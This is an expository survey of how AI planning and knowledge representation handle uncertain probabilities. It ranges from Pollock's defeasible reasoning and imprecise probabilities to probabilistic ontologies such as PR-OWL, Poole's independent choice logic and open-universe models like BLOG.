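John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised the objection in 1969, when they proposed writing common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic. Others had suggested attaching a probability to every sentence. McCarthy and Hayes replied that people do not ordinarily have the information to assign such numbers, so a formalism that required them could not express what people do know. In one of their examples, someone looks up a phone number and dials it. The call will normally go through, but the page may be torn out of the directory or the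 line may be down, and nobody can list every such obstacle. McCarthy and Hayes suggested, very tentatively, that a machine could conclude that the call will probably succeed unless it knows of an obstacle. They still expected that the machine would eventually have to reason about the probabilities of some events.

Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, made a similar complaint about programs like MYCIN. Experts readily stated rules but resisted putting numbers on them, and the same expert might give a different number on another day. Most systems performed the same when their builders changed the numbers by less than 30%. Doyle thought the numbers often stood in for exceptions the expert had not spelled out. One rule he discusses recommends high-technology investments, with a strength of 0.8, to clients in a 50% income bracket who study market trends.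 He would drop the 0.8, treat the rule as a default, and have the expert add exceptions, such as clients who will soon need the money, whenever the program gave bad advice.

Doyle conceded that some probabilities come from measurement and cannot always be broken down into exceptions. For these, he suggested assuming the more likely outcome and correcting mistakes later, the same policy the agent followed when it crossed a bridge with a 10% chance of collapse. He also outlined how to recover degrees of belief from defaults, by counting the consistent sets of conclusions they allow and giving larger sets less weight. But if one default is that the bridge is sound and another is that it is unsound, each conclusion gets a probability of one half, even if nearly all such bridges are sound.

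### Cheeseman's reply

According to *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (Parsons, 2009), researchers who felt that probability was not being considered fairly in AI held the field's first conference on uncertainty in 1985. The same year, Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that probability was all anyone needed for reasoning under uncertainty. Cheeseman traced the objection about missing data to the idea that a probability is a frequency. On that view, a doctor would need records of many earlier patients with exactly the same symptoms, and there may be none. Cheeseman defined a probability as a measure of belief in a proposition given particular evidence, and an agent can have such a belief about a case that has never come up before.

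Cheeseman also had a rule for setting beliefs when evidence is short, the principle of *maximum entropy*. Of all the distributions that fit what the agent knows, it should use the one that spreads probability most evenly. It should give each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6. It should do the same for a loaded die if it doesn't know which face is favoured, though it should expect to revise those numbers. If it knows how likely two events are but not whether they are connected, it should treat them as independent. Cheeseman treated the even distribution as a neutral background and did not claim that it creates information. When observations depart from it, the agent has learned something that it should add to what it knows.

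Whether a probability distribution is even depends on how one describes the possibilities. Cheeseman's example is a ship somewhere in the Atlantic. Spreading the probability evenly over the ocean's area makes an equatorial latitude more likely than a polar one, because the ocean is wider there, while spreading it evenly over latitudes makes them equally likely. He argued that background knowledge usually settles which description is right. If the ship has just obeyed a garbled order to move to some latitude, one should spread the probability evenly over latitudes. This argument is reasonable for ships, but a planetary explorer is short of background knowledge as well as data.

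### Thin knowledge

Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, illustrates the problem with a story about a rover on Mars. A rock fall has disabled its solar panels and radio, and it must reach its lander before the cold night drains its battery. In its week there, it has learned to recognise patches of powdery sand by their colour and texture, but the light is fading. A sandstorm is approaching, and the lander may move to a canyon for shelter. The rover has enough power to try the landing site or the canyon, but not both.

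Pollock agrees that the rover must weigh the probabilities of outcomes together with their utilities, but he denies that it can have a complete distribution, with a probability for every combination of the facts that might matter. Just 300 yes-or-no facts have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is a trillion times the number of elementary particles in the universe by the estimate he cites. He calls the rover's knowledge of probabilities "thin" because the probabilities it doesn't know will always vastly outnumber those it does.

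Pollock's solution is *defeasible reasoning*, in which an agent draws a conclusion from limited evidence and holds it until something defeats it. Suppose the rover has learned that sand of a certain reddish colour is soft 95% of the time, but only 60% of the time if it also has a certain texture. When the rover detects that colour in a patch ahead, it infers a 0.95 probability that the patch is soft. If it then detects the texture too, the 60% figure defeats the first because it uses more information about the patch, so the rover plans with a probability of 0.6. It doesn't need a probability for every combination of colour, texture, light and slope.

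This works if the rover has statistics for the combination. Suppose it knows only that sand of that colour is soft 95% of the time and sand of that texture 30% of the time. Neither figure is more specific than the other, so the two inferences defeat each other and leave the rover without a number. A Bayesian could combine them by assuming that colour and texture are independent once one knows whether the sand is soft, but would also need to know how much of all sand is soft. The probability that this sand is soft is 89% if half of all sand is soft, and 67% if 80% of it is. Pollock acknowledged that his theory was a rough sketch and needed more rules for defeating inferences.

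He also objected that subjective probabilities can't guide action, because an agent whose beliefs only have to be coherent can give any uncertain proposition any probability. That is a good objection to relying on coherence alone, but it doesn't apply to Cheeseman, who held that ideal believers with the same information should arrive at the same probability.

### Testing the count

The figure of 2³⁰⁰ is correct for a table that lists every combination, but a planner doesn't have to store such a table. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 combinations, so in general they need 1,048,575 probabilities (the last probability follows from the others because they all add up to 1). In a belief network where no fact has more than three parents, each fact needs at most 2³ = 8 probabilities, so twenty facts need at most 160. Pollock's 300 facts would need at most 2,400. With up to 20 parents each,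 they would need at most about 315 million, which an ordinary laptop can store.

Pollock anticipated this reply and argued that a network that recorded only one in a trillion of the 2³⁰⁰ probabilities would still have 10⁷⁸ links. But a network's size depends on how many parents each fact has, and is not a fixed fraction of the full table. A network of 300 facts can have at most 44,850 links.

He also described a problem that he thought no network of manageable size could represent. There are 300 blocks on a table, and half are greasy, but nobody knows which. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. The arm always succeeds with a dry block but only 10% of the time with a greasy one. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and can pay $1 between pushes to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the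 best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. The first push on a block earns an average of 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53. If the block is still there, it must be greasy, so a second push would earn an average of only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8.

In a network for this problem, as with Mr Holmes's alarm, the arrows run only from cause to effect, so one runs from whether a block is greasy to whether it stays on the table. Pollock mistakenly argued that the arrows would form a loop, because seeing the block still there also affects the probability that it is greasy. Bayes' theorem handles that inference without a second arrow. A more serious complication is that if exactly 150 blocks are greasy, learning about one changes the odds for the others. But if the blocks are taken in order, the chance that the next is greasy depends only on how many of the earlier ones were. A network that keeps a running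 count therefore needs at most about 45,000 probabilities for grease, and a simple formula generates them all.

So the counting argument fails for storage but has more force for computation, because a distribution that is easy to store can still be hard to use. Greg Cooper, who had tested MYCIN's factors with Clancey, proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. Planning adds to the difficulty. Pollock calculated that an agent could reach more than 10⁷⁴⁴ belief states in the block problem. People avoid considering them by noticing that they can think about one block at a time, but none of the planners Pollock surveyed could solve the problem.

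The reply also doesn't explain where the network comes from. Leaving out an arrow is an assumption about the world, and somebody has to know that it is true. Even with an expert to ask, Heckerman and his colleagues needed three years to develop methods for representing dependencies in one field. A rover could learn arrows and probabilities from experience, but to estimate the probability of getting stuck at dusk, in deep sand, with a low battery, it would need to have been in similar situations, and it might not survive enough of them to collect the data.

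### Improving a plan without finding the best one

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that a rover could not find the best plan even if it had the probabilities. A plan for its whole existence would have to specify an action for each of 2³⁰⁰ situations. He allows that a designer might be able to write such a plan for a robot that only delivers mail, but not for a planetary explorer.

The explorer has to make smaller plans, and Pollock thinks there is usually no best one among them. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivery is worth 10 at the first and 8 at the second, and recharging its battery is worth 5. Delivering to the second office and recharging is worth 13, which is more than delivering to the first alone. But delivering to the first and recharging is worth 15, and adding another useful errand would be worth even more.

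Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent merges all the plans it has adopted into a *master plan*, *M*. It adopts a change *C* if the change raises the expected value of the whole:

EV(*M* with *C*) − EV(*M*) > 0.

A change can add some plans and delete others. For example, an agent with a one-ton truck might plan to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in one trip, at the risk of breaking the springs. If it has time for two trips, it can replace this plan with two separate ones. The agent keeps a plan only until it finds a better one. In Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, by contrast, an agent settles for a plan that reaches a set threshold.

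Suppose that staying at the river would mean a loss of 20 because of the delay. Crossing a bridge with a 10% risk has an expected loss of 10, so adding the crossing to the master plan improves it. The detour has a loss of 1 and would improve the plan further, but the agent benefits only if it thinks of the detour before it has to act. Pollock accepts this because an agent cannot wait for a search that may never end. His proposal is a sensible way to handle limited time, but it does not answer the objection about missing numbers, because the agent still has to compare expected values.

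### Planning with a list of outcomes

Some planners avoid probabilities by preparing for a list of possible outcomes. Pryor and Collins's *Planning for Contingencies* (1996) describes one called Cassandra. Its designer specifies each source of uncertainty and all its possible outcomes. Cassandra makes a plan for each outcome that could affect the goal, labels each step with the outcomes it is for, and adds steps to find out which outcome has occurred. For example, if the goal is to have a coin heads up, the plan is to toss it, look at it, and turn it over if it shows tails.

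Cassandra accepts only plans that achieve the goal whatever happens. Whether the risk of collapse was 10% or one in a million, it would reject the plan of simply crossing the bridge. It would accept the detour, or an inspection followed by a choice between bridge and detour, but without information about likelihoods it cannot judge whether the inspection is worthwhile. If the detour could also fail, there might be no acceptable plan. Pryor and Collins acknowledge that they did not consider whether an outcome is worth planning for.

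The list must also be complete, which is the difficulty McCarthy and Hayes had with the phone call. Pollock makes the same point in *Planning Agents* with the example of feeding a cat. Opening a can and putting the food in a bowl usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose, or is frightened by the dishwasher, and one could add exceptions forever. Without probabilities, the designer doesn't have to estimate them, but it is harder to decide which exceptions to ignore.

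*Epsilon-safe planning* uses probabilities to make that decision. Goldman and Boddy (2013), in a paper first presented in 1994, describe planners that look for a plan whose probability of success is at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. These planners work on the most probable branches first and can stop once they reach the target, leaving unlikely branches without a plan. Goldman and Boddy considered maximising expected utility the right approach in principle, but found it hard to translate a planner's goals into utilities. Engineers who build risky systems often set a maximum failure rate for the same reason.

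The bound ε has the same weakness as any fixed threshold, because the right maximum risk depends on how bad a failure would be. But the planner doesn't need exact probabilities. If ε is 5% and the rover knows that the bridge's risk is at most 5%, crossing is acceptable whatever the exact risk is.

Goldman and Boddy's simplest version assumes that the outcomes of different actions are independent, and they use a skiing trip to show how this can go wrong. There is a 10% chance of a blizzard. Two mountain roads lead to different resorts, and each has a 10% chance of being clear in a blizzard and a 99.9% chance otherwise, so each is clear about 91% of the time. If the roads were independent, a plan to try one and then the other would succeed 99.2% of the time. But a blizzard usually blocks both, so the plan succeeds only 91.9% of the time, and assuming independence would make it wrongly appear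 to meet a 95% requirement. Once the skier finds the first road blocked, the chance that the second is clear falls to 11%, and it may be better to fly to Switzerland.

Maximum entropy would lead to the same error if the planner knew only that each road was clear 91% of the time. Cheeseman could reply that the planner had used its information correctly and would discover the connection from later trips. This is a good defence for a skier with many trips ahead, but a weaker one for a rover that may not survive its first failure. Goldman and Boddy's other solution is to have the planner build a belief network alongside the plan, but somebody must already have told it about blizzards.

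### When the probability is a range

An agent that doesn't know an exact probability may still know a range that contains it. Kyburg (1989), in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, bases such ranges on statistics and combines them with definite facts. His agent treats a statement as a fact for planning purposes if the evidence makes it probable enough. An engineer who measures a gap as 23.40, with a typical error of 0.05, can take it as practically certain that the gap is between 23.25 and 23.55 and design a bridge accordingly. But the agent cannot freely combine such facts. If each of 100 bridges independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that they all are is only 37%.

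For decisions about anything less certain, Kyburg's agent calculates a range of expected utilities. It can rule out an option if another is better throughout the range, but Kyburg writes that then "it is not clear what the next step should be". Suppose the bridge's chance of collapse is between 0.5% and 5%. If a collapse has a utility of −100 and the detour has a utility of −1, the expected utility of crossing is between −5 and −0.5. Either option could be better, so the agent can't choose between them by comparing expected utilities.

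One way to reach a verdict is *maximin*, which in its oldest form ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The agent would therefore take the detour however safe the bridge was. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder version, which compares each action's worst expected value within the range of probabilities. Alternatively, the agent can pick a best guess, such as the middle of the range, and maximise expected utility as usual. The middle is 2.75% if one measures distance by subtraction and about 1.6% if one measures it by ratios. The table shows the verdicts for different detour penalties.

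| Cost of detour | Milder maximin (plans on 5%) | Best guess of 2.75% | Best guess of 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| 2 | Detour | Detour | Cross |
| 3 | Detour | Cross | Cross |
| 6 | Cross | Cross | Cross |

The two best guesses lead to different choices when the detour means a loss of 2. This is the same problem as with the ship, since each guess is in the middle of the range on some scale. Maximin avoids choosing a scale but uses only the upper limit of the range, which may be the least reliable number the agent has. If the true risk is 0.5% and the detour means a loss of 3, maximin makes the agent take the detour, losing 3 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

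### The Ellsberg choices

People often choose as maximin recommends. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $100. The possible bets, with their lowest expected winnings, are:

| Bet | Number of winning balls | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | $0 |
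| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $67 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. In each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet one takes, so the yellow payoff should not affect the choice.

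An agent that uses the milder maximin rule makes both choices, as the table shows. The choices are easy to explain and people often stand by them, so they are at least some evidence that a reasonable agent can treat a known risk differently from an unknown one. A defender of Savage can still say that the choices are irrational and come from a mistake about probability, as people often make.

### Objections to imprecise probabilities

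Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that agents with ranges of probabilities can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't, and another wins 15 if it doesn't rain and loses 10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. If the agent's probability of rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected value of each bet could be as low as −5, so a maximin agent that considers them one at a time refuses both. An agent with a single probability would accept at least one. Pollock's point about the truck helps here, because an agent that evaluates both bets as one plan will accept them.

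Planning ahead is less helpful against *dilation*, in which learning something makes a range wider. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but has no idea whether a distant bridge is sound, so its range for the bridge runs from 0 to 1. A reliable witness tells it that the coin landed heads if and only if the bridge is sound. The probability of heads now equals the probability that the bridge is sound, so it also ranges from 0 to 1. The opposite message would have the same effect. Before hearing either message, a maximin agent would accept a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails, but afterwards it would refuse. It would therefore pay to avoid free information, which an agent that maximises expected utility with a single probability never does. It could resolve in advance to take the bet anyway, but after hearing the message it would no longer want to.

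Ranges can also fail to narrow. If an agent starts with every possible opinion about a kind of bridge, any number of safe crossings will leave some of those opinions almost unchanged. Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* (1996) limits how much evidence it can take to change an opinion. In one version, after *k* failures among *n* bridges, the range for the probability of failure runs from *k*/(*n* + 2) to (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 2). If 198 bridges have all held, the range is 0 to 1%. This is a practical solution, but it replaces an arbitrary probability with the designer's arbitrary choice of 2 in the formula. A larger number would give a wider range.

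### Should an agent go with its best guess?

The dispute resumed in 2025 among people who try to estimate the long-term effects of their actions. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in *Should you go with your best guess?* that when the evidence doesn't favour one number over nearby ones, picking one is arbitrary, and imprecise beliefs are more reasonable. Supporters of precise guesses reply that the agent has to act anyway, and that a single number at least makes its choices consistent.

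They can also point to forecasting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts about world politics to coarser scales and found that this made them less accurate. This is good evidence that people's precise numbers can contain real information even when no frequencies are available. But the forecasters' questions were settled fairly soon, and they could learn from the results. A rover's designers have no such record for a new planet, so the finding gives them little reason to trust a guess of 0.8% over one of 2%.

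Cheeseman had acknowledged that a single number is not always enough. He imagined a black box that outputs digits. The probability that the next digit is a 7 is 0.1 before one has seen any output, and still 0.1 after 10,000 digits in which each has appeared equally often, but the second estimate is unlikely to change much. He argued that this difference doesn't matter if the agent must decide now, but does if it could gather more evidence first.

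The same is true at the bridge. Suppose the agent can inspect the bridge at a cost of 0.4 and learn for certain whether it is sound. If the risk of collapse is 0.5%, inspecting first has an expected cost of 0.405, against 0.5 for crossing without inspecting. If the risk is 5%, inspecting first has an expected cost of 0.45, against 1 for the detour. Inspecting first is also the best option for every probability in between. The agent therefore doesn't need a best guess at the probability to know that it should inspect the bridge, even though it cannot yet tell whether to cross or take the detour.

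## PR-OWL and probabilistic logics: building probability into the description of the world

A belief network can represent uncertainty, but only about a fixed list of variables. Mr Holmes's network describes one house, one alarm and one neighbour, and to cover his whole street he would have to add another set of variables for every house. Ontology languages can express general facts about houses, bridges or people, including ones nobody has listed yet, but they treat every statement as either true or false. Several groups of researchers have tried to combine the two approaches.

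### Why annotations are not enough

The best-known ontology language is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made a standard in 2004. An OWL ontology names *classes* (bridge, river), *properties* (crosses, built by) and *individuals* (the North Bridge). It also contains general statements, such as "every bridge is a structure", from which a program can infer that the North Bridge is a structure.

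The simplest way to add uncertainty is to write a probability next to each statement. Suppose "the North Bridge is sound" and "the South Bridge is sound" each have a probability of 0.9. Those probabilities are the same whether the bridges fail independently or one contractor might have used the same bad steel in both, so an agent can't tell from them how far to rely on the second bridge if the first is unsound. Goldman and Boddy's skier had the same problem with the two mountain roads. Paulo Costa and Kathryn Laskey made this objection to annotation in *PR-OWL: A Framework for Probabilistic Ontologies* (2006).

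*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) describes the same difficulty with earlier logics that attached probabilities to sentences. Each sentence rules out some probability distributions, but it is hard to write a set that leaves exactly one. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed choosing the remaining distribution with maximum entropy, which would treat the two bridges as independent.

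*Markov logic networks* complete the distribution in a related way. They give each logical formula a weight, which makes a possible world more probable with each object that satisfies the formula. Russell objects that adding irrelevant objects can then change the answer. Suppose a world becomes three times as probable for each house where an alarm is ringing and there is an earthquake. Each house then multiplies the total weight of worlds with an earthquake by 3 + 1 = 4, and the total for worlds without one by 1 + 1 = 2. Before anyone has listened for an alarm, the odds of an earthquake are therefore 2 to 1 with one house and 32 to 1 with five.

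Domingos, Kersting, Mooney and Shavlik replied in a letter to Communications of the ACM that Markov logic can express any belief network with general rules, so Russell's claim was wrong. They are right about what the language can express. If a designer chooses weights that form proper probability tables, each house's contributions add up to 1 with or without an earthquake, so unobserved houses have no effect. But the language doesn't require such weights, and Russell's warning applies to weights that a program learned from a street with a different number of houses.

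### PR-OWL's fragments

Costa and Laskey define a *probabilistic ontology* as an explicit, formal representation of knowledge about a domain. It must cover:

- the types of entity in the domain
- their properties
- how they are related
- the processes and events they take part in
- the domain's statistical regularities
- knowledge about the entities that is inconclusive, ambiguous, incomplete, unreliable or conflicting
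- uncertainty about any of the above.

An ordinary ontology can cover the first four. The definition lists what someone must be able to express but not how, so it alone doesn't rule out a poor method such as separate annotations. PR-OWL uses Laskey's *multi-entity Bayesian networks*, which divide a belief network into reusable fragments. Each fragment contains some variables with their probability tables, the parents they depend on, and conditions for when the fragment applies. A program copies the fragment for each individual that meets the conditions and joins the copies into an ordinary belief network.

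For Holmes's street, one fragment could connect the alarm in house *h* to a burglary in *h* and an earthquake in the region where *h* stands. With two houses in one region and three in another, the program builds a network of twelve variables: two for earthquakes, five for burglaries and five for alarms. All the alarms in a region share an earthquake variable, so the network represents their dependence. Someone who wrote the tables by hand would enter 2 + 5 + 5 × 4 = 27 probabilities, while the fragments need six for any number of houses.

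Researchers were already building networks this way in the early 1990s. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) describes ALTERID, a program that constructs a network for each query from general statements. One statement, which applies to every DC-10, gives a 75% chance of heavy smoke if an engine has a bearing fault and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If 2% of engines have the fault, heavy smoke raises the probability of a fault to about 60% for whichever aircraft the user asks about. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed network can succeed if the cases are similar enough, and cite the commercial version of Pathfinder. Every lymph node has the same list of features, so Pathfinder had little need for fragments.

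PR-OWL is written in OWL, so ordinary OWL programs can read its files, though they cannot calculate the probabilities. In the first version, an ontology could contain the property "built by" and a random variable for a bridge's builder without any formal link between them. Rommel Carvalho, working with Costa and Laskey, added the link in PR-OWL 2.

### Which Washington?

Fragments can also represent uncertainty about what a name refers to. "Washington", one of Costa and Laskey's examples, can mean a president, a city or a state. Suppose a haulage company's program reads an order for a delivery to Washington, and the name means the city 50% of the time, the state 30% and the president 20%. The ontology contains the definite fact that only places can receive deliveries. This rules out the president, so the probability of the city rises to 62.5% and that of the state to 37.5%.

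The order later mentions delays on the Washington ferries. Suppose that a customer who means the state is 20 times as likely to mention ferries as one who means the city. If customers mean the same place throughout an order, the odds, which were 5 to 3 for the city, become 12 to 1 for the state, a probability of about 92%. A program with a separate annotation for each mention would update the probability for the ferry mention but still send the truck to the city.

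### Poole's independent choice logic

PR-OWL represents a situation, but a planner also needs to represent what actions do and how good the outcomes are. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013; first presented in 1996) represents both with Poole's *independent choice logic*. The designer lists random choices, gives each possible result a probability, and writes a logic program for the consequences. Once each choice has a result, the program determines everything that is true after any sequence of actions, so each combination of results defines one *possible world*. Because the choices are independent of one another, the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its results.

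Although the choices are independent, the logic program can make other facts depend on one another. In Poole's example, a robot wants to enter a lab whose door is locked with a probability of 0.9. The key is in room 101 with a probability of 0.7 if the door is locked and 0.2 if it is unlocked. Otherwise, it is in room 123. Poole uses three independent choices: whether the door is locked, where the key would be if it were locked, and where the key would be if it were unlocked. The program then uses the second choice if the door is locked and the third if it is unlocked. The probability that the key is in room 101 is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

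The robot follows a conditional plan, which can branch on what its sensors report but not directly on what is true. The expected utility of plan *P* is

EU(*P*) = Σ p(*w*) × u(*w*, *P*), summed over the possible worlds *w*,

where u(*w*, *P*) is the utility of the state in which the plan ends in that world. Entering the lab is worth 1,000 and falling down the stairs −1,000, and the robot adds whatever remains of its initial 200 units of resources.

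In Poole's sample plan, the robot first takes the direct route to room 101, which lowers the utility by 10 and has a 10% chance of a fall. If its sensor detects the key there, the robot picks it up and takes the long, safe route to the door. Otherwise, it looks in room 123. If it finds the key in room 101 and everything works, the utility is 1,000 + 200 − 10 − 70 − 30 = 1,090. If it falls on the way to room 101, the utility is −1,000 + 190 = −810.

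Poole offers this plan to illustrate the calculation, and one can improve the plan using the same numbers. A safe route to room 101 costs 100. Let *V* be the plan's expected utility if the robot reaches room 101 by the direct route. The direct route is worth 0.9*V* − 81 and the safe one *V* − 90, so the safe route is better if *V* is above 90. *V* is probably above 90, since success is worth 1,090.

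Ray Reiter, the logician whose account of how facts persist Poole had adopted, questioned whether an action could have no preconditions. Poole had given picking up the key a success rate of 88%, and Reiter pointed out that this couldn't be right when the robot was 1,000 kilometres away. Poole replied in *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus and Conditional Plans* that the rule that uses the 88% also requires the robot and key to be in the same place. The robot can send the command to its motors anywhere, but if the key is elsewhere, the robot won't end up holding it. A planner that made being in the same place a precondition would have trouble with noisy sensors, because the robot might never be certain that the key was there but still have good reason to try.

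A rival logic by Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque allows a statement such as "the key is in one of these two rooms" without assigning a probability to either room. Poole rejected this because he thought probability should measure all uncertainty. His choice gives every plan a single expected utility, but it requires the numbers that Pollock's rover lacks.

In Poole's approach, the designer uses probabilities to compare plans, and the robot only has to follow a good one. Poole did not claim that the robot itself must reason with probabilities. He expected that the best agents would not do exact probabilistic reasoning, because it is too hard. So his logic builds probability into the designer's description of the world, but the robot may contain no more probability than the office robot with a stored table.

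### The size of STRIPS descriptions

STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, describes an action by its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false, and assumes that everything else stays the same. This assumption avoids the *frame problem*, the need to list everything each action leaves unchanged. In the 1990s, several groups extended this approach by giving an action alternative lists of effects, each with a probability. Picking up a key might have one list with a probability of 0.88, in which the robot holds the key, and an empty list with a probability of 0.12, which changes nothing.

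Poole showed that these descriptions can become exponentially larger than his. Suppose a robot waits while holding a key and a cup, and has a 5% chance of dropping each, independently of the other. Waiting would have no effects if the robot never dropped anything, but it now needs four lists of effects: keep both (0.9025), drop only the key (0.0475), drop only the cup (0.0475), and drop both (0.0025). Each additional object the robot might drop doubles the number of lists, but adds only one rule and one random choice in Poole's logic.

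| Objects held | Lists of effects for waiting | Rules in Poole's logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

The robot can also drop things during any other action, so each of those actions needs the extra lists too. With ten objects and 15 such actions, there are 15,360 lists. Poole's ten rules cover all the actions because, under each rule, the robot keeps holding an object unless it drops it or deliberately puts it down.

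The advantage depends on independence. If the chance of dropping each object can depend in any way on what happens to all the others, Poole's description also grows exponentially, because there are exponentially many probabilities to specify. Simple kinds of dependence still add little to the description; for example, a stumble that makes the robot drop everything needs only one more random choice.

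*A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action* (Davidson and Fehling, 2013; first presented in 1994) describes another way to shorten descriptions. In its example, a robot has to take an object from an office without setting off an alarm. The description of picking up the object covers only direct effects, such as the noise if the object falls. A separate belief network connects noise to the alarm and the alarm to discovery by a guard, and the planner uses this network for every action. The alternative would be a table for each action with the probability of moving from each state to every other, which would take 159,600 probabilities per action for the robot's 400 states.

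Poole's result is therefore an argument against one notation, which designers could repair. For the 2004 planning competition, Håkan Younes and Michael Littman wrote PPDDL, a language that extends STRIPS-style actions and lets one action have several independent random effects. Describing the action of waiting with ten objects then takes ten entries instead of 1,024. Like MYCIN, PPDDL added probabilities to an existing format, but it let designers state which random effects are independent.

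### Unknown objects

Even with fragments, someone usually has to list the houses. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) identifies two common assumptions behind this: that the system knows of every object in advance, and that different names refer to different objects. Russell illustrates them with a system that knows only that Bill is the father of William and the father of Junior. Under both assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he could have one child or any larger number, because William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have other children the system doesn't know about.

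An *open-universe* model drops both assumptions. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced BLOG, a language for such models. A BLOG program describes how to generate a world at random, including how many objects it contains. Russell's version of the alarm example first generates one, two or three regions with equal probability, then between zero and four houses in each. It then determines whether each region has an earthquake, whether each house is burgled and whether each house's alarm rings.

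A house has four possible combinations of burglary and alarm, so a region has 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 possible histories. Three regions allow 682³, and the total for one, two or three regions is 317,680,374 worlds. The program is a few lines long and assigns each of these worlds a probability.

Observations can then change belief about how many objects there are. Suppose an urn holds one ball or two, with equal probability, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Two blue draws have a probability of 1/2 if there is one ball and 3/8 if there are two, so they raise the probability of a single ball from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 57%. If the first draw is blue and the second is green, there must be two balls.

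An ordinary belief network can handle this urn if it has a variable for whether the second ball exists. This approach becomes awkward when the number of balls has no obvious maximum. BLOG can draw the number of objects from a distribution with no upper limit, and *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* shows that languages like Poole's can often do the same.

The problem arises whenever a program has to work out from raw data what exists. In 2002, CiteSeer, which indexes academic papers, listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, because it treated differently worded citations as different books. Russell reports that a model that inferred the papers behind the citations had an error rate two to three times lower than CiteSeer's on four test sets.

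His most impressive example is NET-VISA, which he helped to develop. It looks for earthquakes and explosions in data from the stations that monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Nobody knows in advance how many events there have been, each station may miss an event, and 90% of the detections are false alarms. In 2009, the existing automatic system missed 27.4% of 27,294 events with magnitudes between 3 and 4 (about 7,500), while NET-VISA missed 11.1% (about 3,000). By 2015, the treaty organisation had announced that it intended to use NET-VISA.

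### Inference, numbers and use

NET-VISA needed its own inference algorithm, so it is better evidence for its way of representing events than for a general-purpose language. General inference methods usually take a random walk among possible worlds, where a step may change a fact or add or remove an object, and count how often a given answer is true. The walk can take a very long time to give a reliable result. In *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (2012), Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues acknowledged that general methods for open-universe models were far less efficient than those for more restricted languages, and offered a faster general method. *Swift* (2016) describes a compiler that produces inference code for a particular BLOG program. Russell reported speedups of more than 100 times from this approach but still considered general inference too slow.

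Domingos and colleagues disputed this too, writing that many efficient algorithms exist. Russell replied that a method efficient for every such model would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Both can be right, since an algorithm can be efficient for a useful class of models without being efficient for all of them. But a designer has to find out whether a particular model belongs to such a class.

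More expressive logics may be unsuitable for running a planner. In *A logic of time, chance, and action for representing plans*, Haddawy (1996) combined probability with time and with general statements about actions, so that one description of lifting could cover every object. He proved that the logic has no complete set of axioms. He intended it for analysing planners and proving them correct, not for making plans.

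These languages require fewer numbers from an expert, but some are unfamiliar, such as those that specify a distribution for the number of objects or for what a name means. The models are also hard to write. Reiter told Poole that he couldn't work out from the paper's example how to write a description of his own, and Poole responded with a step-by-step guide. If a logician of Reiter's standing needed a guide, a doctor or an engineer would probably need a specialist's help.

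PR-OWL is still mainly a research language. A group at the University of Brasília built an editor and inference program for it, and researchers have used it for prototypes that detect procurement fraud and identify suspicious ships. The W3C has not made it a standard. Markov logic has spread further, at least by its developers' account. Domingos and Lowd (2019) list applications in language understanding, robotics, social networks and computational biology.

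Recent research has continued to look for ways to reduce the computation that inference requires. One approach is *lifted inference*, which treats interchangeable objects as a group instead of calculating for each one. *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models* (Braun and Möller, 2020) extends it to models whose objects are unknown. The paper also cites work by Srivastava and colleagues that brings open-universe models into planning and uses random sampling to find strategies. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) develops a language that can express open-universe models, such as one for a road camera when it is unknown which cars exist, but leaves the formal meaning of these models to future work.

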